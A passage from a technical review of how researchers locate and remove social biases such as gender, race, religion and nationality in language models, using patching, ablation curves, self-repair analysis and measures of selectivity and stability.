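Measured effects are rarely exactly zero, though. If noise alone gives each of the 90 extra components a measured effect of 1 in either direction, the effective number rises from 6.1 to 20.7 and the top-2 share falls to 26%. Many small errors can therefore make a concentrated bias look diffuse. Subtracting the average effect size found in a random control, or counting only effects that exceed it, reduces this problem.

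| Invented list of effects | Top-2 share | Gini coefficient | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ten components | 50% | 0.37 | 6.1 |
| With 90 components of zero effect | 50% | 0.94 | 6.1 |
| With 90 components of effect ±1 | 26% | 0.45 | 20.7 |

Positive and negative effects also need separate totals, because absolute values don't show whether a component supports or opposes the bias. In the nurse example, a component with a positive effect moves the score toward "he" when it takes its "man" value, while one with a negative effect moves it toward "she". An auditor who removes the components with the largest absolute effects could remove some that reduce the bias.

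### How a ranking can mislead

The bias score is one source of error because it is a ratio, so doubling it counts as an effect of +1 but halving it counts as −0.5. A component that doubles the score on half of the prompts and halves it on the rest gets an average effect of +0.25, although its average effect on the log-ratio is zero. A few prompts with very large ratios can also dominate an average. In GPT-2 small, the total effect was 129.4 for stereotypically female occupations and 15.2 for stereotypically male ones. Vig and colleagues suggest that this is because the female occupations are more strongly stereotyped. A ranking based on all prompts together will mostly reflect the occupations with the largest ratios. On a logarithmic scale, the gap between the two groups shrinks from more than eightfold to less than twofold.

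The ratio of "he" to "she" also varies with the template, ranging from 3.0 to 55.4 across the 17 templates for the word "man". Vig and colleagues repeated their analysis with three other measures of effect, including one based on differences between normalised probabilities. They found the same broad patterns, though the effects were less concentrated in absolute terms.

Selecting the heads with the largest measured effects also exaggerates those effects when the measurements are noisy. Suppose that none of the 144 heads has a real effect and each measurement is independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. The top ten will average about 1.9, for a total of about 19. The total for all 144 heads will average zero, with a standard deviation of 12, so the top ten's total will usually match or exceed the whole network's. Vig and colleagues' result is unlikely to be pure noise, because the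 top heads overlapped considerably across versions of their datasets. But they analysed only 87 Winobias sentences for GPT-2 small, and the top effects are probably somewhat inflated.

A held-out ranking avoids this. The researcher ranks components on one set of prompts and calculates the top-k share on another, without changing the order. The two sets should contain different occupations, because a head that responds to "nurse" will rank just as high on a second set of sentences about nurses. Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, use a split of this kind to study why models give outdated answers about who holds an office. They put each organisation or country in only one part of the data. In three of their four models, the layer that most often changed the answer did so about as often on new subjects as on the full data. In the smallest model, the rate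 fell from 72% to 60%, but there were only ten test cases. A ranking that passes this check may still not hold after fine-tuning.

Cost is another difficulty. GPT-2 small has 768 coordinates in the embedding and in each of its 12 layers, or 9,984 in all. Patching each one separately on 2,873 prompts would take nearly 29 million runs. Researchers therefore often use a gradient, which gives the rate at which the score changes as an activation changes:

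change in score ≈ (activation for "man" − activation for "nurse") × gradient of the score at "nurse"

One run on each prompt and one backward pass give an estimate for every component. The estimate assumes that the score changes at a constant rate between the two activations. Suppose a later neuron outputs 0 until an activation a exceeds 1, and a − 1 above that. If a is 0.5 for "nurse" and 3 for "man", patching in the "man" value raises the neuron's output from 0 to 2. But the gradient at 0.5 is zero, so the estimated effect is also zero. Patching only the components with the highest estimates would miss this error, so a researcher should also patch a random sample of those with low estimates.

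The approximation can work well for large units. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares a gradient method with direct interventions in two models that generate text by filling in masked words. They agreed closely on which layers mattered for recalling facts. The comparison averaged over windows of ten layers, which can hide errors in the estimates for single neurons.

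### Gender compared with other biases

Most of this evidence concerns gender, which may be unusually easy to locate. *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2025) compares gender with race in one model, OLMo-7B-Instruct. When asked to write short descriptions of patients with a given disease, the model made 98% of sarcoidosis patients and 94% of multiple sclerosis patients female, compared with about 64% and 76% in US studies.

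Ahsan and colleagues then took the output of an MLP layer at the word "Male" in "The patient is Male" and copied it to the last token of the disease's name. Copying the output from layer 18 had the largest effect on the probability that the model would write "Male", but at normal strength it did not change the patient's gender in the generated descriptions. When they multiplied the activation by two or more, every patient became male. The quality of the text, which they measured with a second language model, hardly changed.

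The need for scaling weakens the case that the model stores gender in layer 18. The layer may never produce an activation at twice its normal size, and a large enough change in many other places might work too. In one test, the patch worked without scaling. Copying the activation for "preeclampsia", a condition of pregnancy, into a prompt about colon cancer raised the share of female patients from 8% to 96%. The required strength therefore depends on the source of the activation and the direction of the change.

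The effect also carried over to another task. Ahsan and colleagues took an activation from "prostate" and patched it into Vig and colleagues' occupation templates, using 20 sentences to choose a scaling factor of 5. The patch changed "she" to a male pronoun in 25 of the 26 remaining sentences. This is good evidence that layer 18 can pass on a general signal for "male". It does not show that the association between nurses and women comes from that layer, because a strong enough signal for "male" could override an association stored anywhere in the model.

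Race was harder to change. The model described 74% of patients with hepatitis B as Asian and 69% of those with sarcoidosis as Black. An early layer (4) and several middle ones (18 to 20) affected these shares, but patching one layer had a weaker effect than it did for gender, even with scaling. Patching a layer together with five neighbours on each side, up to eleven layers in all, worked better. Ahsan and colleagues conclude that information about race is more dispersed than information about gender.

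This conclusion is plausible, but the comparison between gender and race is uneven. The gender patch has to turn one of two categories into the other, while the race patch has to produce a particular category out of several, and the source word may represent that category poorly. Patching eleven layers also changes much more of the network than patching one, so some improvement is likely wherever the information is located. A fairer test would use the same windows of layers for both attributes, compare the results with those from random sets of layers of the same size, and include a concentration measure for each attribute.

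In a 2026 survey, Zhang and colleagues claim more broadly that demographic, social and cultural biases other than gender are "often encoded more diffusely". They cite Ahsan and colleagues' race result as evidence from several language models, but it came from only one.

In *Attention Speaks Volumes*, Adiga, Nushi and Chandrasekaran (2025) gave models ambiguous questions about two people, such as whether a grandfather or his grandson was uncomfortable using a phone. For each prompt, they ranked the layers by how much attention the last token paid to the person the model favoured, then reduced that attention in the top three. These layers were usually in the last third of the network. In GPT-J, intervening in them reduced bias more than intervening in random layers for every category tested, including age, religion and race.

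If racial bias were much more diffuse than gender bias, an intervention in three layers should reduce it much less. On a scale where 1 means no bias, the average gain in GPT-J was 0.38 for gender identity, 0.37 for nationality, 0.32 for race and ethnicity, and 0.15 for religion. Religion improved much less than the other categories, but gender improved only slightly more than nationality and race.

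This does not measure mediation effects. Halving a large amount of attention changes more than halving a small amount, which gives the top layers an advantage over random ones. Ranking layers by the gap in attention between the two people, which seems closer to the bias itself, gave worse results than ranking by attention to the favoured person. The top layers may simply be where the model chooses between any two people in a prompt. It is still unclear whether other biases are more diffuse than gender bias.

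### The largest effect and the best place to edit

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether the layer with the largest mediation effect is the best one to edit, using facts rather than social bias. They used causal tracing, a form of patching that adds noise to the subject of a sentence such as "Paris is located in", restores the original activations in a few layers and measures how far the probability of the right answer recovers. They then replaced the fact with a false one using ROME, a method that makes a small change to the weights of one MLP layer.

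For 652 facts known to GPT-J, the tracing effect at layer 6 correlated at −0.13 with the success of editing the fact at that layer. In most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. The editing method, ROME, succeeded more than 96% of the time in every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, and tracing never explained more than a further 3.2% of the variation.

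Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information the model has gathered across several other layers: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Tracing finds the layers that carry a fact in normal operation, while an edit must be made in a layer where it can affect the output. They warn that their findings may not apply to other kinds of knowledge or to models larger than GPT-J, which has six billion parameters.

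In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) tried to make Alpaca-7B more truthful by editing 16 of its 1,024 attention heads. With a simple edit, heads chosen by a probe worked much better than random heads. But when they trained the best possible edit for each set of heads, random sets often did just as well. They also tested 24 random heads one at a time, and for five of them, editing that head alone made the model about as truthful as fine-tuning all its attention layers did. They chose the original heads with a probe, not by mediation effects, but their result shows that a successful edit is poor evidence that a behaviour is located where the edit was made.

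In their work on outdated answers, Hossain and colleagues copied ("patched") the final token's activation from a prompt with a date, such as "As of 2024". At the best layer, this made the models switch to the newer answer in 72% to 85% of cases, but between 6 and 14 neighbouring layers worked almost as well. They also tried adding a fixed vector, the average change that the date produced at the best layer. This worked at least as well in an early layer, where patching did almost nothing, as it did at the best layer for patching. In Mistral 7B, it corrected 45% of answers in the early layer and 32% in the later one. In their data, the date shifts early-layer activations in much the same way for every question, which may explain why a fixed vector works well there. At the best layer for patching, the shift varies from question to question.

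The mismatch does not occur in every model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* tested two models, LLaDA and Dream. In LLaDA, the layers with large tracing effects were also the best ones to edit, with a rank correlation of 0.98. In Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because edits kept working in later layers where the tracing effects had faded. Since tracing was a reliable guide in only one model, the researchers chose where to edit by trying edits across layers and token positions and measuring the results.

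## How behaviour changes as more components are removed

A researcher can remove the top-ranked component, then the top two, then the top three, and plot the bias score against the number removed. This removal curve shows the combined effect of removing several components, which a list of single effects doesn't show, and tests whether the top components are necessary for the bias. To test whether they are sufficient, the researcher can plot a keep-only curve by keeping the top-ranked components and ablating everything else. Vig and colleagues' result that ten heads match all 144 is a single point on a curve that tests sufficiency.

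### Drawing the curves

For the nurse example, a removal curve takes five steps:

1. Rank the components on one set of prompts by how much each raises the bias, so that components that oppose it come last.
2. On a second set of prompts, with different occupations, remove the top component, then the top two, and so on, without changing the order.
3. Plot the bias score itself at each point.
4. At each point, also remove the same number of randomly chosen components of the same type from the same layers, with enough random draws to show how much the result varies.
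5. At each point, run a test of general ability, such as how well the model predicts ordinary text.

Removing random components and testing the model's abilities help show whether the bias fell only because the model was damaged. This is a greater risk with a keep-only curve, which starts with nearly the whole network ablated.

Researchers can also build the ability test into the ranking. *Fairness-Aware Structured Pruning in Transformers* (2023) measures how removing each attention head changes a model's bias, then removes the heads that contribute most to that bias but keeps those that language modelling depends on. Ordinary pruning methods, which remove the heads that matter least for performance, did not make the models fairer.

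### Three models with four heads

In the nurse example, the logit of "she" is about 2 higher than the logit of "he". Three invented models each produce this tilt of 2 with four heads, A to D. In the dominant-head model, A adds 1.7 and the others add 0.1 each. In the equal-heads model, each head adds 0.5. In the either-head model, A and B form an OR gate, so either one alone produces the full tilt, and C and D do nothing. The table shows the tilt as a researcher removes or keeps the heads in alphabetical order.

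| Number of heads removed or kept | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominant head, removal | 2.0 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Dominant head, keep-only | 0 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Equal heads, removal | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Equal heads, keep-only | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Either head, removal | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Either head, keep-only | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

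If one head dominates, the removal curve drops steeply and then flattens. If the heads contribute equally, the curve is a straight line. In the either-head model, removing A leaves the curve flat, and removing B as well drops it to zero.

Adding the two curves shows whether the heads act independently. In the dominant-head and equal-heads models, the removal and keep-only values always add up to 2, the full tilt. In the either-head model, they add up to 4 at one head, because A alone produces the full tilt, and so does B when A is removed. A sum above the full tilt is a sign of redundancy. If the bias needed A and B together, the sum at one head would be 0.

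The ranking also fails for the either-head model. Removing any one head has no effect, so all four tie at zero and their order is arbitrary. In half of the possible orders, A or B comes last, and the tilt stays at 2 until that head is removed. The resulting curve looks like evidence of a very diffuse bias, even though A and B carry all of it.

One remedy is to rank the remaining components again after each removal. Once A is gone, removing B has an effect of 2, so B ranks first. For GPT-2 small's 144 heads, this takes at most 10,440 tests. Testing every possible set is practical only for small groups, because four heads require 16 tests but 144 require more than 10⁴³. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests every possible set for a small group of neurons, on questions that require a model to combine two facts. It warns that removing one component at a time can overstate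 its role as well as understate it.

*Attention Pruning* (Dasu, 2025) searches for sets of attention heads to remove without testing every set. It uses simulated annealing, a random search that sometimes accepts a worse set to avoid getting stuck. The search runs on faster surrogate models instead of the language model. This method reduced gender bias by up to 40%. The search also had to preserve the model's usefulness, so the remaining bias may come from heads it had to keep.

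### Redundancy and self-repair

The best-studied example of redundancy comes from a grammar task. Given "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small predicts "Mary", and a few attention heads called name movers copy that name to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports that removing these primary heads lowers the correct name's lead only from 2.58 to 2.36 logits. Removing a known backup head lowers the lead by 0.05 while the primary heads are intact and by 0.10 once they are gone. Removing randomly chosen heads has almost no effect in either case.

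McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found something similar in a seven-billion-parameter model. They gave it 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport a player plays, and removed one layer's attention output at a time. Often a later attention layer then contributed more to the right answer. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the word the model ranks highest, also lowered it less. For middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. This effect, called self-repair, occurred even though the model was trained without dropout, a method that switches off random parts of a network during training and had earlier been suggested as the cause.

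Self-repair distorts rankings based on the effect of removing each component. If later layers restore 70% of what a head contributes, removing a head that adds 1.0 to the score lowers it by only 0.3, so that head ranks below one that adds 0.4 but gets no repair. McGrath and colleagues warn that choosing components from such rankings does not fully reflect how the intact network works.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed individual heads from several families of models and measured how much the rest of the model compensated on ordinary text. In their example, a head adds 0.5 to the correct word's logit, but removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, so the repair is 0.3. Repair was usually partial and varied greatly from word to word, and sometimes the model did better without the head. They think partial repair rarely hides the most important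 heads, because a few heads matter so much more than the rest. Borderline heads are more likely to be misclassified by a cut-off.

Some of this repair happens without any component responding, because the model divides the final vector by a measure of its size before computing the logits. Removing a head usually shrinks the vector, so the division amplifies everything that remains. In the equal-heads model, removing one head should lower the tilt from 2 to 1.5. If the vector also shrinks by 10%, the measured tilt is 1.5/0.9, or 1.67, and the head seems to contribute 0.33 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate, very roughly, that this offsets about 30% of a head's direct contribution. They suggest holding the divisor fixed during the ablation, or at least avoiding zero ablation, which tends to change the vector's size most.

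Opposition and backup can also produce the same small drop. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to the tilt. If a later neuron always subtracts 70% of what the head adds, the tilt is 0.3, and removing the head eliminates it. If the later neuron is instead a backup that adds 0.7 only when the head is gone, removing the head lowers the tilt from 1.0 to 0.7. The drop is 0.3 in both cases, even though most of the bias remains in the second. Removing only the later neuron distinguishes the two cases, because the tilt rises to 1.0 if the neuron was opposing the head and stays the same if it was a backup.

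### Do backups switch on?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair involves nothing switching on. They asked four models with seven to nine billion parameters whether factual statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried between 53% and 57% of the effect on the verdict. They then changed the signal from these core neurons gradually and measured how much each of 81 later units contributed. For 68 of them, the contribution followed a line with a slope reliably different from zero:

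contribution = own + γλ

Here λ is the strength of the core signal. It is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the signal favours neither answer, and −1 when the signal has its value for the opposite answer. Of the 68 units, 52 had a negative γ, so they contributed more to the verdict as the core signal weakened. Ahmad and colleagues call these units counterweights. According to them, the link is always present and ablation only reveals it.

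*Conditional Co-Ablation* reports data that fit this account. When it weakened the primary heads in steps of 25%, the damage from removing a backup head rose from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104. These increases are almost equal, whereas a backup that switched on at some threshold would produce a jump.

An auditor can't tell from a straight line whether the bias will survive, though. For that, the auditor needs the "own" term, which is what a unit contributes without the core signal. The opposing neuron in the example above has own = 0 and γ = −0.7, while a backup with a proportional response has own = 0.7 and γ = −0.7. Both respond equally to the loss of the head, but at λ = 0 the opposing neuron contributes nothing and the backup contributes 0.7.

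It is also unclear whether all self-repair has the same explanation. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the repair in the name task to two heads that normally suppress the name the model is about to predict, and describes a qualitatively different mechanism in the backup heads. Ahmad and colleagues found that seven of the ten heads they could test on that task followed their line. Their main evidence comes from one kind of question with a one-word answer, and none of it concerns social bias.

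They also explain how zero ablation can overshoot. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 for "nurse" and 1 for "man", so the neutral midpoint is 2. Setting the activation to 0 moves it past the midpoint and even past its "man" value, which could turn a preference for "she" into a preference for "he". Mean ablation sets the activation near the midpoint on average, though not for every pair of prompts.

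The choice of ablation method seems to matter more for single neurons than for whole components. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that zero and mean ablation of whole components produced highly correlated drops in accuracy across six tasks. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* found that zero ablation and resampling (inserting a value from another input) gave completely conflicting results for the same neurons. An auditor working with single neurons should plot the curve with more than one kind of ablation.

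Some behaviours have no backups that a search can find. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) identified circuits that process whether something is alive, deleted them and searched the remaining edges again. In all four models, the second search found almost nothing. The paper acknowledges that a backup could still exist if it involves many weak edges or appears only on other data. The same check would be useful after removing a bias circuit, because a second search could reveal backups that the original ranking missed.

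### Two curves for "us versus them" bias

The choice of vertical axis can reverse the apparent result. In *Localized, unstable, and entangled*, the prompts include "Consider yourself liberals. We are so", and the score is the probability of positive next words minus the probability of negative ones. The researchers ranked the edges by using gradients to estimate how much the score would change if each edge carried the value it has when "abc" replaces "liberals" in the prompt.

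The paper plots the attribution score as the top-ranked edges are removed. In GPT-2 small and Llama-3 8B, the score falls by at least 90% within the first 5% of edges. In Llama-2 7B, the top 1% of edges accounts for more than 70% of the score for positivity toward the ingroup. The paper concludes that a small fraction of the edges accounts for most of the measured bias.

But the attribution score comes from the same estimates that determined the ranking. If it is a sum over the edges still in place, removing the largest estimates first is bound to lower it quickly, and the plot only shows the top-k share in another form. The curve would be just as steep if every top edge had a backup. The paper also patched the top edges and measured the bias score itself, with much smaller effects:

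| Model | Edges in the top 1% | Fall in bias, ranked edges | Fall in bias, random edges | Fall in HellaSwag, ranked edges | Fall in HellaSwag, random edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 325 | 3.24% | 1.62% | 7.00% | 5.45% |
| GPT-2 large | 8,107 | 14.76% | 5.69% | 23.68% | 28.95% |
| Llama-2 7B | 5,423 | 26.41% | 6.27% | 64.23% | 65.57% |
| Llama-3 8B | 5,423 | 35.60% | 9.88% | 53.98% | 50.44% |

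Removing the ranked edges reduced the bias two to four times as much as removing random ones, so the ranking found edges that matter more than average. But even in Llama-3, nearly two-thirds of the measured bias remained.

Patching more edges made little difference in the Llama models. Going from the top 1% to the top 10% adds almost 49,000 edges, yet the reduction in score went from 26.41% to 27.02% in Llama-2 and from 35.60% to 35.43% in Llama-3. One possible reason is that the curve had reached its floor. Patching every edge would give the model's score on the replacement prompt, "Consider yourself abc. We are so". That prompt still contains "we" and may have a positive score, in which case patching could not bring the score to zero. A removal curve made by patching should therefore include the score on the replacement prompt as a horizontal line.

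The evidence from keeping only a few edges is also weaker than the attribution curve suggests. The paper kept 30 edges and reported the absolute difference between the resulting score and the full model's score. For positivity toward the ingroup in GPT-2 small, the full score was 0.277 and the difference was 0.168. If the circuit's score was the lower of the two, it kept (0.277 − 0.168)/0.277, or 39%, of the bias. The same calculation gives 14% for GPT-2 large, 19% for Llama-2 and 36% for Llama-3. For the outgroup score, the shares range from 15% to 31%. Thirty edges are about 0.006% of the edges in Llama-3, so keeping a third of the score would be remarkable, but interpreting that result requires knowing how much of the score 30 random edges would keep.

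In GPT-2 small, the top 30 edges alone kept about 39% of the ingroup score, but patching the top 325 removed only about 3% of the bias. This difference may reflect redundancy, because if edges contributed independently and in the same direction, patching 325 should have removed at least as much as the top 30 kept. However, the two tests may have used somewhat different rankings and scores, and the ranking ignores sign, so edges with opposite effects could also have cancelled out.

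By the paper's definition, a higher score means more positive next words, yet the full models scored higher on outgroup prompts than on ingroup prompts in all four cases (0.267 against 0.233 in Llama-3, for example). Unless the sign of the outgroup score was reversed, the next-word measure shows the opposite of a preference for "us". The expected preference does appear in continuations of 30 word pieces, where the ingroup led by 0.057 to 0.108 on a similar measure. A removal curve for those longer continuations would be more informative.

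Patching also damaged the models so severely that none of them would be usable. The table includes HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose a sensible continuation. Accuracy on CoLA, which tests whether a model can recognise grammatical sentences, fell by 9% to 21% with the top 1% of edges patched. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing between. On WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, it rose by about 440 in GPT-2 small and 101,000 in Llama-3, whose whole vocabulary has 128,256 tokens. Patching random edges raised perplexity even more in every model but reduced the bias less, so damage alone doesn't explain the difference between the ranked and random edges.

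The paper compared the 300 top-ranked edges for positivity toward the ingroup with the 300 for negativity toward the outgroup. The two sets shared 76% of their edges in GPT-2 small, 69% in GPT-2 large, 51% in Llama-2 and 33% in Llama-3, compared with less than 1% expected by chance. An auditor who drew the removal curve for only one half of the bias could miss many of the edges behind the other half, especially in the larger models. After fine-tuning on Shakespeare, GPT-2 small kept 92% of its top ingroup edges but Llama-2 kept only 2%, so a curve drawn before fine-tuning may describe the wrong edges afterwards.

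### Removing neurons without knowing their sign

Martra, Martínez Cámara and Ureña López (2026), in *Fairness Pruning*, removed at most 40 neurons at a time from three models with up to about three billion parameters. They compared prompts that differ in one word, such as "The [Christian/Muslim] was applying for the job", and ranked the MLP neurons by how much their activation differed between the two versions, using the average absolute difference. They then zeroed the top-ranked neurons and measured bias with BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions. Some BBQ questions leave out the information needed to answer, so the right answer is that nobody can tell, while others include it. A positive score means the model leans toward the stereotype.

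| Model | Neurons removed | Religious bias, ambiguous questions | Religious bias, answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0 | 5.33% | 3.74% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1 | 5.00% | 4.76% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 5 | 3.67% | 4.63% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 40 | 6.67% | 6.62% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0 | 6.00% | 3.84% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5 | 6.67% | 4.00% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 20 | 1.50% | −1.67% |

In the smaller model, removing five neurons reduced the bias on ambiguous questions by almost a third, but removing 40 increased it. In the larger model, removing 20 neurons turned the bias on answerable questions into a slight lean against the stereotype.

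Martra and colleagues attribute this to the ranking, which measures how strongly a neuron responds but not whether it raises or lowers the bias. Suppose four neurons contribute 1.5, −1.2, 1.0 and 0.7 to a tilt of 2. Removing them in order of absolute size takes the tilt from 2 to 0.5, 1.7, 0.7 and finally 0. The curve zigzags even though the neurons don't interact. A signed ranking would remove the three positive ones first, and the curve would fall steadily past zero. Martra and colleagues plan to use prompts for which they know in advance which version produces the biased response, so that they can calculate the sign of each neuron's contribution.

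The top-ranked neuron for religion in the smaller model scored 32% higher than the next, but removing it alone barely changed the overall BBQ score and left five of nine generated texts unchanged. The paper takes this as evidence that the rest of the circuit compensates. That is possible, but the ranking measures only how a neuron responds to the changed word. A neuron can respond strongly to "Muslim" without affecting the model's answers, in which case there is nothing to compensate for. Removing this neuron along with other candidates, and comparing the joint effect with the sum of their individual effects, would help distinguish the two explanations.

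The same caution applies to their finding that the final layer had the highest average score in every combination of model, language and category. The ranking doesn't adjust for how large a neuron's activations usually are, so a layer with large activations will score highly whether or not it contributes more to the bias.

Some of the movement in the table may also be noise. All the scores on ambiguous questions are multiples of 1/600, which suggests about 600 questions. The fall from 5.33% to 3.67% would then be a net shift of ten answers. If 25 answers switched at random between the stereotyped and the opposite option, the net count would typically move by about ten. The tables have no results for randomly chosen neurons, which would show how far the score moves when any five neurons are zeroed. The changes after removing 20 neurons from the larger model are bigger and harder to explain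 as noise.

Removing neurons had little effect on general ability where it was measured. The smaller model kept an average of 99.49% of its performance across five benchmarks when sets of five and 20 neurons were removed. That average does not include the removal of 40 neurons, which increased religious bias. The ability tests on the larger model also did not cover the removal of the 20 religion neurons, which reversed the sign of the bias.

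## Whether the concentrated parts are specific to the bias and stable

A small set of parts can account for most of a measured bias without explaining it. The model may use those parts for all text. For example, the edge from GPT-2's last MLP layer to the logits helps determine every next word, so cutting it changes many predictions besides the balance between "he" and "she". The set may also change when a researcher rewords the prompts or trains the model a little further, in which case the result holds only for one experiment. An auditor therefore needs to check whether the top-ranked parts are specific to the bias (selectivity) and whether the same parts rank highly after such changes (stability).

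### Measuring selectivity and stability

Selectivity is how far an intervention changes the bias without changing other abilities. A simple measure is

selectivity = share of bias removed − share of ability lost

If removing 400 edges lowers the bias by 30% and a grammar score by 5%, selectivity is the difference, 25 percentage points. The grammar score should count only performance above guessing, because a model that falls from 60% to 50% on a yes-or-no test has lost a sixth of its raw score but is now doing no better than guessing. Repeating the calculation for randomly chosen edges shows how much selectivity to expect by chance.

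Whether the parts appear specific to the bias depends on which other ability the researcher tests. A grammar test shows whether the model still works in general. A stricter test checks whether the model still has knowledge that is easy to confuse with the bias, such as that Lynne is usually a woman's name.

For stability, a researcher ranks the parts twice under different conditions and compares the two top-k lists:

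overlap = number of parts on both lists / k

Two random lists of k parts out of n share k/n of their parts on average. Two lists of the top 400 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges would therefore share 1.2% of their edges by chance. Some papers instead report the Jaccard index, which is the number of parts on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If two lists of equal length share a fraction s of their parts, their Jaccard index is s/(2 − s), so lists that share half their parts have an index of 0.33.

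Overlap above chance is easy to get, because edges such as the one into the logits rank highly for almost any prompt. The overlap with a list for an unrelated task is a better baseline.

### Nationality and gender bias in GPT-2 and Llama-2

Chandna, Bashir and Sen (2025), in *Dissecting Bias in LLMs*, tested both specificity and stability in GPT-2 small, GPT-2 large and Llama-2. For nationality bias, they used prompts such as "Afghan people are so" for 224 nationalities, and a second version that began with "As expected,". For gender bias, they used 320 professions in the prompt "The doctor did a mistake, and everyone scolded" and in a second version that replaced the mistake and scolding with a miracle and praise.

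They considered two scores, both based on the model's ten most probable next words. One subtracts the probability of negative words from that of positive words (or female from male). The other adds up the probabilities of only the positive (or male) words. They chose the second because it usually changed less when they kept only the top-ranked edges. This choice makes the circuits look more complete. The second score also doesn't really measure tilt, because an edge that makes the model more confident that an adjective comes next can raise the probability of both positive and negative words and still count as a bias edge.

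They ranked the edges by gradient estimates, taking the replacement values from a more neutral prompt about "Emirati" people or a "broadcaster". The edge from the last MLP layer to the logits ranked highest for nationality in both GPT-2 models and for gender in Llama-2. Removing the top 40% of edges in GPT-2 small and Llama-2, or the top 60% in GPT-2 large, lowered the score by 90%. They call these "a few edges", but if the percentages refer to all edges, 40% of GPT-2 small's is about 13,000.

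They then replaced the values on far fewer top edges: 400 in GPT-2 small, 1,000 in GPT-2 large and 3,000 in Llama-2. They measured the bias again, along with performance on the grammar test CoLA and on CoNLL-2003, which tests whether a model can recognise names of people, places and organisations.

| Model | Prompts | Change in bias | Change on CoLA | Change on CoNLL-2003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Nationality | −35.88% | −22.6% | −20.40% |
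| GPT-2 small | Nationality, "As expected" | −30.37% | −18.13% | −12.63% |
| GPT-2 small | Gender, mistake | −21.85% | −0.66% | −2.70% |
| GPT-2 small | Gender, miracle | −19.86% | −2.55% | −2.83% |
| GPT-2 large | Nationality | +8.89% | −3.09% | −6.03% |
| GPT-2 large | Nationality, "As expected" | −71.30% | −4.67% | −3.37% |
| GPT-2 large | Gender, mistake | −2.87% | −6.43% | −0.18% |
| GPT-2 large | Gender, miracle | −1.15% | −10.00% | −1.23% |
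| Llama-2 | Nationality | −9.16% | −2.10% | −0.01% |
| Llama-2 | Nationality, "As expected" | −35.40% | −0.01% | +0.01% |
| Llama-2 | Gender, mistake | −28.84% | −5.70% | −6.28% |
| Llama-2 | Gender, miracle | −25.00% | −7.08% | −3.90% |

How specific the edges are to the bias varies widely. In Llama-2, removing one set of edges reduced nationality bias by about a third with almost no loss of other abilities. In GPT-2 large, removing the gender edges reduced grammatical ability more than it reduced bias.

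Chandna and colleagues attribute the losses to components that the bias shares with other language tasks. That may be right, but they report no control with random edges. In *Localized, unstable, and entangled*, random edges did about as much damage as ranked ones. The intervention also differed between the tests. For CoLA, they took the replacement values from a copy of the sentence with "XYZ" in place of every noun. A model that loses every noun may judge grammar badly for reasons unrelated to the edges' role in the bias.

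The nationality edges are also unstable. In GPT-2 large, adding "As expected," to the prompts changed the result from a small increase in bias to a 71% decrease. The top edges overlapped little between the two nationality templates but substantially between the two gender templates, even though the gender templates differ more in meaning.

The bias itself may have changed with the wording. Chandna and colleagues sorted the nationalities by whether the model's next words were mostly positive or mostly negative. In GPT-2 small, 92 were positive with the plain prompt and 141 with "As expected,", so at least 49 nationalities changed category. In GPT-2 large, at least 70 did. The split between male and female professions hardly changed in GPT-2 small, going from 293 male and 27 female to 291 and 29. If a behaviour changes with the prompt, the circuit that explains it can't be expected to stay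 the same. A change in the bias doesn't explain the Llama-2 result, because 216 nationalities were positive with both prompts.

Chandna and colleagues also found little overlap between nationality edges and gender edges, and concluded that the two biases have largely separate circuits. But the two sets of edges come from different templates, and changing the template alone replaced most of the nationality edges. To separate the effect of the bias from the effect of the template, a researcher would need to measure both biases with the same template.

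Finally, they fine-tuned the models on Shakespeare, which is unrelated to the prompts. They say this left the bias unchanged, but the top edges changed noticeably in all three models. This included GPT-2 small, which had kept nearly all of its top "us versus them" edges in a similar test.

### Profession stereotypes in Gemma-2

In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2026) used the stricter kind of ability test. They removed sparse autoencoder features to reduce stereotypes about professions, then checked whether the model could still tell which gender or race a name suggests. They gave Gemma-2-9B lists of eight names or professions and asked it to write a label after each, such as "Male" or "Female". The 400 names have known labels but the 41 professions don't, so always labelling a sheriff "Male" is a stereotype.

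They measured the bias for each profession as the divergence of the model's answers from a reference:

KL = Σ P(c) log₂(P(c)/R(c))

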